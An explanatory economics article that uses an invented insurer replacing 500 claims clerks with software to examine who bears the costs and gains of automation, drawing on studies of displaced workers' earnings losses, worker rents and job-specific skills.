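# Who Bears the Costs of Automation When Firms Cut Jobs

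## One automation decision and the people it affects

Automation means giving machines or software work that people did before. Firms mostly do it to save money, and when they save by employing fewer workers, the losses and gains tend to go to different people. Workers whose jobs are cut may lose a large part of their income. Customers pay slightly less than they otherwise would, shareholders earn slightly more, and some workers elsewhere see more demand for their work. People often call this pattern "concentrated losses, diffuse gains" and use it to explain why a change that makes a country richer overall can still meet fierce resistance.

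The shorthand is popular, but it is unclear how well it fits automation. An invented case with round numbers makes it easier to see what it means.

### An insurer replaces 500 clerks

An insurance company has 10 million customers and 100 million shares. It pays 500 clerks $60,000 a year each to process claims, a total of $30 million a year. It then buys software that does the same work for $10 million a year and dismisses the clerks, saving $20 million a year. Half of the saving goes into lower premiums and half into profit. The clerks all find other jobs, but at $40,000 a year, so each is $20,000 a year worse off.

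| Group | Number | Change for each, per year | Change for the group, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10 million | +$1 | +$10 million |
| Shares | 100 million | +10 cents | +$10 million |
| Clerks | 500 | −$20,000 | −$10 million |
| Net | | | +$10 million |

Total gains of $20 million exceed total losses of $10 million, and yet one clerk loses 20,000 times what one customer gains.

The extra $10 million is real output, as a second calculation confirms. The insurer still processes every claim, and 500 people now do other work, worth $20 million a year if their pay reflects its value. Subtracting the $10 million of other resources that the software uses leaves $10 million. This result depends heavily on what happens to the clerks. If they had found only jobs paying $20,000, they would have lost $20 million in total and the surplus would be zero. If they spend the first year out of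 work, they lose $30 million that year, against gains of $20 million (leaving aside taxes and unemployment benefits).

Each clerk is a displaced worker, someone who loses a job because the employer no longer needs a person to do the work, not because of anything the worker did. Economists use the word incidence for who ends up bearing a cost or receiving a gain, rather than who first pays or receives it. The insurer receives the $20 million first, but the incidence of the saving is on its customers and shareholders. Their shares depend on price pass-through, the share of a cost saving that reaches customers as lower prices, which is one half here. The clerks lose $20,000 each whatever the pass-through. Full pass-through would give each customer $2 and shareholders nothing, while no pass-through would give shareholders 20 cents a share.

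A loss or gain is concentrated when it is large for each of a few people and diffuse when it is small for each of many, whatever the group's total. The clerks together lose $10 million and the customers together gain the same amount, but the loss is concentrated and the gain diffuse because there are far fewer clerks than customers. The shareholders are harder to classify because they gain 10 cents a share, so each person's gain depends on how many shares they own. An investor with 200,000 shares gains as much as one clerk loses, and a family that owns a tenth of the company collects $1 million a year.

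Each of the 500 clerks is a named loser, someone who can be identified, here from the personnel department's list, as having lost a job to a particular automation decision. If the insurer had instead promised no layoffs and left posts empty as clerks retired or quit, it would eventually have saved the same amount. The losers would have been people who might have filled those posts, such as a school-leaver who applied the next spring and found no vacancy. She would be an unnamed loser, because nobody could identify her as someone automation had made worse off, and she probably wouldn't know it herself.

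Real cases often look more like this slow version. *Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) examines Dutch firms that spent unusually large amounts on automation between 2000 and 2016. In the year of the investment, about 2% more of the long-serving staff left than at similar firms that automated later. Over five years, the extra departures added up to less than 13%. The data could not show whether those people lost their jobs or chose to leave. By comparison, research on mass layoffs usually looks at firms that shed at least 30% of their workforce.

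### Who else bears the cost

Layoff notices are a poor guide to who loses when a firm automates, and how much. Some people who receive a notice lose very little, such as a clerk who was about to retire and takes a severance payment. Some people who are never laid off also lose.

*How innovation affects labor markets* (Korinek, 2022) traces the effects of a single firm's innovation through five channels. In the direct channel, the firm needs less of some kinds of labour for the same output. In the demand channel, a cheaper or better product sells more, so the firm may hire some people back. The third and fourth channels are the firm's suppliers, which gain or lose orders, and its competitors, which lose customers. Finally, the rest of the economy has to absorb the workers the firm no longer needs, which requires pay for their kind of work to fall.

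The last two channels matter a good deal in the insurer's case because cheaper premiums would draw customers away from rival insurers, whose clerks would then have less work. Korinek cites two studies that found employment rose at firms that adopted industrial robots and fell at their competitors, so workers can lose their jobs because a rival firm automated, even if their own employer did not.

The effect on pay can be large in total but barely noticeable to each person. If the 500 clerks look for work in a city with 20,000 other office workers who earn $40,000, and the extra competition lowers those workers' pay by 1%, each of them loses $400 a year. Together they lose $8 million, almost as much as the clerks themselves, and their employers gain the same $8 million. The overall sum doesn't change, but the losses are spread across many more people than the table suggests. In a similar example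 from Korinek, a fast-food chain introduces a robot that replaces 10% of its unskilled staff and needs additional engineers to run it. After all five channels have taken effect, unskilled workers' total wages are more than $200 million lower and skilled workers' more than $100 million higher. These figures are calculated from a model, not measured, but they show a loss for a whole class of workers, most of whom the chain never employed.

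### Automation, other layoffs, and the difference between a task and a job

Firms also dismiss people when sales fall, when they move work to cheaper workers abroad, or when they merge two departments. The reason for the cuts affects who gains. When an insurer lays off clerks because it is selling fewer policies, it is limiting a loss, and there may be no gain for anyone to share. Offshoring saves the firm money and also benefits the foreign workers who get the jobs. Technology can also end jobs without automating them. Bessen and colleagues give the example of telegraph operators, whose work disappeared because people stopped sending telegrams.

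These cases are hard to tell apart in practice, and official statistics do little to distinguish them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers Americans aged 20 and over who lost or left a job for one of three reasons. Between 2023 and 2025, employers displaced 3.3 million people who had held their jobs for at least three years. Of these, 44.4% said that their position or shift had been abolished, 32.6% that the plant or company had closed or moved, and 22.9% that there was not enough work. Since automation is not one of the listed reasons, the insurer's clerks would presumably choose the first, as would people whose jobs were cut in a merger. A clerk at the rival insurer would choose the third.

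Employers' announcements do mention automation, but they are an unreliable measure of its spread. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, gives 75,321 announced job cuts in the United States for November 2026. Insurers accounted for 5,711 of them, the industry's highest monthly figure on record. The previous record was from November 2008, during the financial crisis, when employers were not attributing cuts to software. *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), an article on the same count in the trade magazine Human Resources Director, reports that employers across all industries named AI as a reason for 20,992 of November's cuts and economic conditions for 25,107. The AI figure for October was 1,265. Technology does not spread sixteenfold in a month, so the AI figures must depend heavily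 on when large employers publish their plans and how they explain them. The magazine also cautions that nobody has verified the stated reasons and that announced cuts do not always become job losses.

Attribution is also difficult because software takes over tasks, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Suppose the insurer had 1,000 clerks who each spent half the day keying in claim forms and half on the telephone with customers. Software that reads the forms removes half of each clerk's tasks but does not by itself eliminate any jobs. The 500 dismissals happen when managers combine the remaining telephone work into 500 full-time posts. They could have kept all 1,000 clerks and answered calls faster, but that would have left no payroll saving to pay for the software.

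Automation has rarely taken over all the tasks in an occupation. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen and colleagues found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work, yet the number of tellers rose. This offers workers limited reassurance, because an occupation can survive while most of the people in it lose their jobs. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that when AT&T installed mechanical switching in American cities between 1920 and 1940, local employment of telephone operators fell by 50 to 80% within a decade. The occupational data also stop in 2010, so they can't show how many of a clerk's tasks present-day software can handle.

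### Where new work comes from, and who gets it

Of the $30 million that used to pay the 500 clerks, the software company now receives $10 million, customers have $10 million more to spend on other things, and shareholders have the rest. Somebody has to produce whatever they buy, so employing 500 fewer clerks doesn't mean there are 500 fewer jobs overall. Concluding that it does assumes there is a fixed amount of work to go round, a mistaken belief that the British economist David Schloss called the "theory of the Lump of Labour" in 1891.

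Lower prices can even raise employment in the industry that automates. American textile mills needed less and less labour per yard of cloth throughout the nineteenth century, but employment grew. Bessen and colleagues explain that people owned few clothes and bought far more as cloth got cheaper. By the mid-twentieth century, people already had plenty of clothes. Productivity kept rising at about the same rate, but demand no longer kept up, and the number of cotton textile workers fell from 400,000 in 1940 to under 20,000. The insurer probably resembles the later textile industry, since few people will buy a second policy because the price falls by a dollar.

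New kinds of work are the other source of jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, contrast displacement, in which machines take over tasks from workers, with reinstatement, in which new tasks appear that people do better than machines. The two effects need not balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower employment growth of the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Autor and colleagues also warn that Schloss's argument is not conclusive, since workers' share of US national income has fallen by about a tenth since the early 2000s.

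Even when enough new work appears, the clerks may not get it. Between 2011 and 2023, 18% of American workers held kinds of jobs that had emerged since 1970, according to the Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), a summary of the study by Autor and colleagues. These jobs pay more than comparable older ones, especially when the work is tied to new technology. Workers under 30 are the most likely to hold them, and those aged 55 to 64, such as a 58-year-old claims clerk, are the least likely. More educated workers are more likely to hold them at every career stage. For workers without a college degree, recent new work has mostly been in health and personal services, where pay tends to be lower. The study doesn't follow displaced workers, so it doesn't show how many clerks move into new kinds of jobs.

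### The claim, and where it could fail

The claim is that automation's losses fall heavily on identifiable workers while its gains spread thinly over many people, and that this difference shapes politics. A clerk with $20,000 a year at stake has a strong reason to join a union, call a legislator or change her vote, while a customer with $1 at stake has little reason to act. The claim could be wrong at several points.

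- The losses may be small or short-lived. The clerks' permanent $20,000 is an assumption, and the average worker at the Dutch firms lost only about 11% of one year's pay, spread over five years. Averages like that can hide a few people who lost a great deal.
- Much of the loss may be diffuse too, if it reaches people mainly through lower pay across a whole occupation or through vacancies that never open.
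- The gains may be concentrated. If pass-through is low and a few families own most of the shares, the biggest winner from the insurer's decision gains far more than any clerk loses.
- Total gains may not exceed total losses, particularly if displaced workers stay unemployed for long.
- Workers and voters may be unable to tell automation from a weak economy or a merger. A clerk who blames the recession will not campaign against software.
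- The politics may not follow from the sums. Five hundred clerks scattered over several states are very few votes, whereas the insurer is a single organised party with $20 million a year at stake and can afford lobbyists. And people who have lost nothing themselves may still oppose automation, because they expect to be next or because they think it unfair.

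## What displaced workers lose

The insurer's clerks permanently lost a third of their pay. Economists have studied real displaced workers for decades, mostly after mass layoffs, and estimate lasting losses ranging from nothing to about a third of earnings. Much of the variation depends on how many other people lose their jobs at the same time and whether employers still want the worker's skills.

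### Measuring the loss

The earnings loss from displacement is the gap between what a worker earns after losing a job and what she would have earned had she kept it. Economists estimate the second amount from the earnings of similar workers who kept their jobs. For example, a clerk might earn $15,000 a quarter before a layoff and $10,000 a quarter two years later. If similar clerks who kept their jobs got raises of 5% in that time, she would probably be earning $15,750 had she stayed, so her loss is $5,750 a quarter rather than the $5,000 drop in her pay.

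An event study makes this comparison for thousands of people at once. Because they lose their jobs at different dates, the researcher counts time from each person's own layoff and estimates the average gap in each quarter afterwards. As a check, the researcher also estimates the gap in the quarters before the layoff. If the future job losers were already falling behind long before their firms got into trouble, they were probably a different kind of worker, and the layoff may not explain the later gap.

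Most of this work follows Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*. They had quarterly earnings records from 1974 to 1986 for 5% of Pennsylvania's wage and salary workers, and could link each worker to a firm. In the working-paper version of 1992, Jacobson and colleagues model the earnings y of worker i in quarter t as

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βxᵢₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

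Here αᵢ is the worker's permanent level of earnings, γₜ is the general change in earnings that quarter, and βxᵢₜ adjusts for age and sex. Dᵏᵢₜ equals 1 if the worker left the firm k quarters earlier and 0 otherwise, with negative values of k for the quarters before leaving. Each δₖ is the average effect of displacement on earnings k quarters after the worker left, and together the δs are the result. εᵢₜ is the part of earnings the other terms don't explain. A second version gives every worker a separate growth trend, in case firms tend to lay off people whose pay was already growing slowly.

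Everyone in the study had worked for the same firm since at least 1974, and those who left did so between 1980 and 1986, after six or more years of service. The records did not distinguish layoffs from resignations, so Jacobson and colleagues separated out people whose firms had shrunk to more than 30% below their late-1970s peak, reasoning that few people leave such a firm by choice or because of poor work. Many later researchers did something similar. Much of the evidence on job loss concerns mass layoffs mainly because those are the separations researchers can most confidently call involuntary.

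### Losses after mass layoffs

Six years after leaving their jobs, the Pennsylvania workers from shrinking firms still earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, or 25% of their earlier earnings. The gap hardly closed after the third year. Their earnings had started slipping about three years before they left, and by their last quarter on the job they were already earning about $1,000 less than expected. Jacobson and colleagues would have found a loss nearly 50% smaller if they had used only the year before the layoff as their baseline.

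Losses varied widely by place and industry. Displaced workers around Pittsburgh, where unemployment was very high, lost $700 a quarter more than those around Philadelphia. Even so, Jacobson and colleagues estimate that if the whole state's economy had been as strong as Philadelphia's, the average loss would have been only 30% smaller. Manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job earned 18 to 20% less than expected, while those who had to leave manufacturing earned 38% less. Five years after losing their jobs, former primary-metals workers were losing $11,200 a year. Former finance and services workers, the group closest to the insurer's clerks, were losing $2,530 a year, about 11% of what the typical leaver in the study had earned before.

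Workers who kept their jobs after the layoffs also fell behind in pay, relative to workers who stayed with their employers across the state. As a result, Jacobson and colleagues' estimate of the loss to workers who left was about 20% smaller when they compared them with coworkers who had stayed at the same firms instead of with stayers statewide.

Later American estimates are broadly similar. The Scholars Strategy Network's *The Human Downsides of Job Loss in Good Times and Bad* summarizes several decades of research and reports that earnings fall by 30 to 60% in the year after a job loss and are still 13 to 32% lower five or more years later. *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers* (2016) notes that some studies find losses as long as 20 years afterwards. For people who lost their jobs in the Great Recession, *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (2020) attributes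 most of the lost earnings to lower hourly wages, which dropped at displacement and recovered slowly if at all. The loss of skills useful mainly in the old job, or of an unusually good match between worker and employer, seems to explain more of the decline than the loss of an employer that paid well.

How much displaced workers lose in earnings depends heavily on the country. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2022) applied one research design to seven European countries. Losses were smallest in Denmark and Sweden and three times as high in Italy, Spain and Portugal, with France and Austria in between. The main reason was that displaced workers in southern Europe were less likely to find another job at all.

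Two features of the original design bias the estimates in opposite directions. The comparison workers in Pennsylvania kept their jobs through 1986, but a worker who survives one round of layoffs can't count on that. Part of the measured gap reflects the comparison group's good luck, which makes the loss look too large. Jacobson and colleagues also left out anyone who went a full calendar year without wages in the state. About a fifth of long-serving workers who left their employers never earned a wage in Pennsylvania again. Many of them had retired, moved away or started a business, but others never found work, and leaving them out makes the loss look too small.

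Workers' losses also depend on how many people lose their jobs together. In the Pennsylvania data, people who left firms that had not shrunk much saw their earnings fall by only half as much, and recovered within three to five years. That comparison is weak because some of them presumably resigned to take better jobs. *Reconsidering the Cost of Job Loss* (Cederlöf, 2025) avoids this problem by using data from Sweden, where firms making layoffs follow a last-in-first-out rule. It compares workers just either side of the seniority cut-off, where length of service decides who goes, rather than ability or choice. Only people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs had permanent losses, while those from smaller layoffs recovered fully. Large layoffs kept people unemployed for longer and led some to stop working altogether. Cederlöf suggests this may be because they affect the whole local labour market.

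### Workers at firms that automated

None of these studies isolates job losses caused by automation. The Dutch study by Bessen and colleagues comes much closer, because it starts with firms' spending on automation and then follows their workers. Its estimate of the average loss has fallen slightly across versions, from 11% of one year's earnings to 10%, and then to 9% in the published article (Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*).

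Dutch firms record what they pay outside specialists for automation, such as self-service check-outs, warehouse systems and automated customer service. In the July 2020 version of their paper, Bessen and colleagues define an automation event as a year in which this spending, as a share of the firm's other costs, is at least three times the firm's average for all other years. A firm that usually spends 0.2% would have an event in a year when it spent 0.6%. If a firm had several events, they use the largest. Of 35,567 firms observed between 2000 and 2016, 29% had at least one event.

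Bessen and colleagues compared workers at automating firms with workers at firms whose own automation event came at least five years later, matching the workers on industry, year and past income. They did not use firms that never had an automation event, because employment at automating firms grew about 2 percentage points a year faster, so workers at the slower-growing firms would be a poor guide to what would have happened without automation. They followed incumbents, workers who had been with their firm for at least three years.

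The average incumbent lost 1% of annual pay in the year of the event, and the loss grew by half a percentage point a year to reach 3% in the fifth year. These losses add up to 10% of one year's pay, or about €4,000. The loss grew because incumbents left their firms gradually. In the fifth year, 12.5% of those still there left, against 8.8% in the comparison group.

Other researchers using the same records have found that mass layoffs in the Netherlands permanently lower people's wages. Bessen and colleagues found no clear sign of this after automation. They attribute the lost income mainly to time without work, an average of 13 extra days over the five years. But 13 days is about 4% of a year, which would explain well under half of a loss equal to 10% of a year's pay. A fall of little more than 1% in daily pay over the five years would explain the rest, and the study may not be precise enough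 to detect a fall that small.

Unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost earnings. Workers aged 50 and over lost more than younger ones, mostly because they took longer to find new jobs, according to Bessen and colleagues. Early retirement also rose, from 1.7% of incumbents to about 2%. Workers who had joined less than three years before the firm automated lost nothing on average, perhaps because they had fewer skills tied to the firm, or because managers had hired them with the new technology in mind. Incumbents also lost nothing when firms made unusually large purchases of computers, so the losses are not a general result of investing in technology. New bosses may explain some of the losses, which were somewhat smaller when the researchers excluded firms that had recently hired a highly paid newcomer.

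The average loss covers all incumbents, including the large majority who would have stayed or left regardless of the automation. If the whole 11% loss in the January 2020 version fell on the just under 13% of incumbents who left because of the automation, each of them lost about 85% of a year's pay, or €29,000, over five years. At that rate, a clerk on $60,000 would lose $51,000. This calculation is rough, since some stayers may have lost pay and some leavers may have resigned, but it makes the Dutch result look much less mild.

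That is about half the $100,000 that each of the insurer's clerks loses in the same period. It is also less than a Pennsylvania worker lost, since 25% a year for five years comes to one and a quarter years' pay. The difference would be bigger in later years if daily pay really does hold up, because a Dutch leaver would stop losing income once she found work, while the Pennsylvania worker would go on losing a quarter of his pay. The Dutch study does not show whether those losses stop, because its average loss was still growing when the five years ended.

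### When the occupation itself has changed

A displaced clerk can return to her old pay only if employers still want the kind of work she did. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change.

Among displaced workers, those from occupations where demand for computer and software skills had risen fastest lost the most earnings, and the loss came mainly from people who changed occupation. Braxton and Taska report this in *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, a short summary of their study. They used the text of nearly all online job vacancies to measure how much more often adverts for each occupation asked for these skills in 2017 than in 2007. The earnings data came from a national survey of displaced workers.

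The 45% is an estimate of how much technology adds to the cost of losing a job for any reason, not the share of layoffs that technology causes or the cost of being replaced by a machine. For example, a bookkeeper might lose her job because her employer ran out of customers and closed, even though it had not automated anything. If other firms now want bookkeepers who know software she has never used, she might become a receptionist, a job her existing skills qualify her for, and earn less.

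This may not hold for every period. *Trade Sensitivity, Technology, and Labor Displacement* covers people who lost jobs in 1984–86 and 1989–91. It found that workers in industries investing heavily in computers lost their jobs more often but did no worse afterwards than other displaced workers. An industry's computer spending is a cruder measure than the skills an occupation requires, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the earlier one.

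In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion to Braxton and Taska with a different method. They compared the wording of important patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation, and linked the results to American earnings records from 1978 to 2016. When new technology resembled the routine tasks of a worker's job, that worker's later earnings fell. Over half of the average effect came from workers becoming more likely to change employer and take a large pay cut at the same time. As at the Dutch firms, the average loss was modest, but a minority of workers lost heavily. Unlike in the Netherlands, the youngest workers did about as badly as the oldest.

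Even technology that made workers more useful could hurt those already in the job. Employment in the affected occupations rose and new entrants earned more, but existing workers' earnings fell modestly, particularly if they were older or better paid than their colleagues. They may have been paid extra for knowing the old methods.

The most widely reported long-term figures come from an April 2026 analysis by Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels. They used data on more than 20,000 Americans from two long-running surveys, one of people born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other of people born in the 1980s. Over the ten years after losing a job, the real earnings of people displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman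 just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*). Roughly half of the 10-point gap is therefore associated specifically with losing a job to technology, and the rest with job loss in general.

People displaced by technology also took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and started their next job with a real pay cut more than 3% larger. Wallace, in *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment*, CNN's report on the analysis, describes the immediate cut for other displaced workers as negligible. The mass-layoff studies found much larger first-year losses, of 30 to 60%. A likely explanation for the difference is that those studies concentrate on people with years of service, whereas the surveys include many young people who had not been in their jobs long. Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over the decade as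 other people displaced by technology.

Mei and Rindels identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most steeply in each decade since 1980, and treated anyone who lost a job in one of them as displaced by technology. They did not know why any particular person had lost a job, so this method would include a typist whose employer went bankrupt and miss a worker whom software replaced in a growing occupation. The 5-point difference is therefore better evidence about the harm from losing a job in a shrinking occupation than about the harm from losing a job to automation.

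### Health, mortality and family life

Job loss can shorten lives. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter matched earnings records for men in Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s to Social Security death records from 1980 to 2006. They found higher death rates among men who had lost long-held jobs at firms making large cuts. The size of the cuts matters because poor health can itself lead to job loss, and a firm that cuts much of its workforce is less likely to be singling out sick workers. The death records covered the whole country, so they included men who had left Pennsylvania.

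The result from Pennsylvania in the early 1980s may not apply to a Dutch warehouse worker who spends a few months between jobs. That was an unusually bad time and place to lose a job, and displaced Americans often lose health insurance along with their pay.

Leaving a job may be good for some people's health. Ahammer, Caliendo and Degenhardt (2025) studied workers in Upper Austria who lost physically or mentally demanding jobs in mass layoffs, and compared those who had good chances of returning to such work with those who did not. Each 1% of extra pay from strenuous work came with 0.5% more healthcare spending. A foundry worker who moves to a lighter job may earn less but be healthier, although a claims clerk has less to gain in this way.

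Effects on families are harder to isolate. Goldman's economists found that people displaced by technology between the ages of 25 and 35 built up less wealth than people who had never been displaced, largely because they bought homes later. They were also less likely to be married at any given age. Some of these gaps may reflect differences between the two groups that existed before the displacement.

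### How far the results apply to gradual automation and AI

Estimates from mass layoffs may well overstate how much each worker loses to gradual automation. Most of the classic evidence comes from recessions or declining regions, where hundreds of people with the same skills were looking for work at once. A clerk who leaves an insurer in an ordinary year faces less competition because few others are leaving. The Swedish results suggest she would recover, and the Dutch results suggest she would at least keep her rate of pay.

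But the same estimates could understate a claims clerk's loss if automation reduces demand for clerks everywhere. After an ordinary bankruptcy, customers move to rival firms, which then need staff. If every insurer buys the claims software within a couple of years, each may lay off only a few clerks, but clerks as a group would face something like a mass layoff. The Dutch study would partly miss this harm. If competition from the firms that automated first was already hurting workers at the comparison firms, the measured gap between the two groups of workers is too small.

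People displaced by technology fare worse than other displaced workers, and Goldman's economists found that a recession widened this gap by about three weeks of unemployment. It also raised their risks of becoming unemployed again and of leaving the labour force by 5 percentage points each.

Most evidence on AI so far concerns the number of jobs, not what happens to the people who lose them. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares hiring and departures between workers aged 22 to 24 and those aged 35 to 44, in industries more and less exposed to AI. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) uses employment by occupation to work out how many lost jobs the studies that found no effect could have missed. Neither paper follows individuals from a lost job to their next one. Goldman's ten-year figures, which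 news reports presented as a warning about AI, are based on earlier technologies. Equivalent figures for people who lost jobs to AI in 2025 will not be available until 2035.

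## Why the losses stay with particular workers

A layoff does little harm to someone who can start an equally good job the next day. Many models of economic growth assume that all workers can do this. As Green, Kogan and colleagues point out in *Winners and Losers* (2025), workers in these models move freely from declining firms to expanding ones, and investors protect themselves by owning shares in many firms.

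In such an economy, automation could still lower pay, but the dismissed workers would not bear the loss alone. If every office in the insurer's city paid $60,000 for clerical work, and competition from the dismissed clerks lowered that by 1%, each clerk in the city would lose $600 a year, whether or not she had been dismissed. Full insurance would also spread the loss. The dismissed clerks would take worse jobs, but insurance would make up the $20,000 difference in pay, and everyone who paid premiums would bear a little of the cost.

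The losses stay with particular workers because some jobs pay more than others for the same work, some skills are useless to other employers, most people look for work near home, and hardly anyone can insure against a pay cut.

### Jobs that pay more than the alternatives

A clerk who earns $60,000 at the insurer but could earn only $40,000 elsewhere receives a worker rent of $20,000, the part of her wage above what her next best job would pay. If her job is cut, she loses that $20,000. Employers pay rents because higher wages give staff something to lose if they slack off or quit, unions bargain for higher pay, and licensing rules limit who can compete for a job. More people want these jobs than can have them, so a dismissed worker can't simply move to another one.

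Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that rents also influence which jobs firms automate. Their model starts with a base wage w, which a given group of workers earns in jobs that pay no rent. Other jobs pay w × µ, where µ is greater than 1. If the clerks' base wage is $40,000, µ at the insurer is 1.5. When a machine becomes available for a task, the firm compares what a unit of output costs either way, and automates if

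wµ / ψ ≥ c

where ψ is how much a worker produces and c is the machine's cost per unit. A higher µ makes labour more expensive without making the machine any better. Suppose software costs $50,000 a year for each clerk it replaces. An insurer that pays its clerks $60,000 will buy it, while one that pays $45,000 for the same work will not.

Firms may automate well-paid jobs even if inventors did not target them. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that new machines are equally likely to suit jobs with high and low rents, and prove that the jobs firms choose to automate will still carry higher rents than average. The workers then move to jobs with smaller rents or none, a loss that Acemoglu and Restrepo call rent dissipation.

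In the simplest version of the model, the proportional change in a group's average pay is

g/λ − δ/λ − (m − 1)δ

Here g is the growth in total output, δ is the share of the group's work that firms automate, and λ measures how easily firms can substitute one task for another. The ratio m is the average µ in the automated jobs divided by the group's average µ. The term g/λ is a gain, because cheaper production raises demand for all workers. The term δ/λ is the fall in the base wage as firms need less of the group's labour, and (m − 1)δ is the lost rent.

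When clerks' base wage falls, they become cheaper to hire, and firms give them some tasks that receptionists or sales staff used to do, so those workers bear part of the loss. Clerks, the exposed group, bear all of a lost rent, because losing it doesn't make them cheaper to hire. A clerk who loses a rent has moved to a worse-paying job, but that job pays what it would have paid anyway.

### When profitable automation makes society poorer

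Suppose the insurer's clerks could find only jobs paying $15,000, so each loses $45,000 a year. Together they lose $22.5 million a year. The insurer still saves $20 million a year and goes ahead, but society is $2.5 million a year worse off. The insurer has no reason to notice, because it compares the software's cost of $20,000 per clerk with the $60,000 wage, not with the $15,000 a clerk can produce in another job.

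The clerks could in principle prevent this waste by offering to work for $19,000, which is less than the software costs and more than they could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo's result depends on something stopping wages from adjusting enough, such as a union contract, a pay norm or the firm's need to keep staff motivated. They note that the inefficiency would not arise if workers and firms bargained efficiently over jobs as well as pay. But each clerk would still lose $41,000 by accepting $19,000, so flexible wages would do little to reduce the concentrated loss.

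A 75% pay cut is far larger than the average in studies of displaced workers. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for the United States between 1980 and 2016, the waste comes from small savings rather than large pay cuts. They estimate that the automated jobs paid about 35% more than workers' alternatives, and they take the average cost saving from automation to be 30%. A firm was therefore paying $135 for work that would earn $100 elsewhere. Automation saves the firm 30% of that, or $40.50, while the workers lose $35, so the net gain to society is $5.50.

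In this simple calculation, lost rents cancel 86% of the saving. Acemoglu and Restrepo's full estimate, which also allows for workers taking over tasks from one another, is 60 to 90%. The cost savings alone would have raised productivity by 3% over the period, but the net gain was 0.3 to 1.3%.

To measure rents, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and immigrant status. When firms automated 10 percentage points more of a group's work, pay in the lower part of that group fell by about 16% relative to less exposed groups, while pay between the 70th and 90th percentiles fell by 25 to 30%. They interpret the additional fall as lost rents. At the very top, pay fell only about as much as at the bottom, which fits the model if some of the best jobs cannot be automated.

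They also found that exposed groups had moved out of industries and occupations that showed signs of high rents, such as few resignations. Some jobs pay more because they are dangerous or monotonous, and automating those jobs isn't wasteful, since the worker who loses the extra pay also escapes those conditions. Adjusting for job quality reduced one estimate of the rents from 37% to 28%.

Automation accounts for 52% of the rise in wage inequality between the groups since 1980. Lost rents account for 10 of those 52 percentage points, and lower demand for the groups' labour accounts for the other 42. By this estimate, most of the harm came from lower pay for large groups of people, a loss spread more widely than that of the insurer's clerks.

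The claim that firms automate too much, which some proposals to tax automation rely on, is less certain than the finding on inequality. It depends on the difference between firms' savings and workers' lost rents, which are similar in size. If machines saved firms 25% instead of 30%, the same calculation would give a small loss for society, and if they saved 40%, lost rents would cancel only 65% of the saving. The claim also depends on whether the extra pay was rent. If some of it rewarded scarce skills that the machines then made obsolete, workers lost just as much, but less of the automation was wasteful.

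### Skills that other employers don't need

Job-specific skills raise pay in one firm, occupation or industry but lose value elsewhere. A clerk who has spent 15 years learning one insurer's policies, forms and exceptions may be worth $60,000 to that insurer and much less to any other employer.

Kogan and colleagues, who matched the wording of patents to the tasks in each occupation, estimated the resulting losses in a November 2025 revision of their study. Workers at the 90th percentile of exposure to labour-saving technology earned 2.2 to 2.9% less over the next five years than workers at the median. They were also 1.1 percentage points more likely to change employer and suffer a steep fall in earnings, against a normal risk of about 17%. That small increase accounts for much of the average decline because people in this group earned about 60% less over five years than they had before. Their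 loss is larger than that from a typical layoff because the group includes only people whose earnings fell sharply.

Most of these losses don't show up in occupation-wide averages. Average pay in the exposed jobs fell by only about 0.4%, probably because the average no longer included the people who had left.

Technology that raised demand for an occupation but still hurt people already in it provides better evidence that skills matter. The best-paid 5% of existing workers lost 4.6% of their earnings, while those paid less than most of their peers lost almost nothing. New entrants earned 2.4 to 4.1% more than similar existing workers had earned before, which would not have happened if the technology had simply reduced the need for labour.

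With labour-saving technology, losses were about the same for well-paid and badly paid workers in the same occupation and industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that better-paid members of exposed groups lost more. These findings could both be right, because rents may differ mainly between industries and occupations, and comparing workers within a single occupation and industry would miss that.

Some of the gains go to other workers in the same industry as those who lose. Workers in an industry with one standard deviation more exposure to new technology earned about 2.5% more over five years, after adjustment for how much the technology affected their own tasks. So the same software might raise an underwriter's pay and eliminate a claims clerk's job. Kogan and colleagues are more cautious about this result because it compares workers in different industries, which may differ in other ways.

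### Why new hires share the gains but not the losses

Workers lose more when a rival innovates than they gain when their own employer does. Green and colleagues linked patents held by listed American firms to the earnings records of 780,000 people, and valued each patent by how much the firm's share price rose when the patent was granted. When a firm's own innovation rose by one standard deviation, its profits grew by 5.6% over five years and its existing workers' earnings by 0.8%. An equivalent rise in competitors' innovation lowered profits by 4.1% and earnings by 1.2%.

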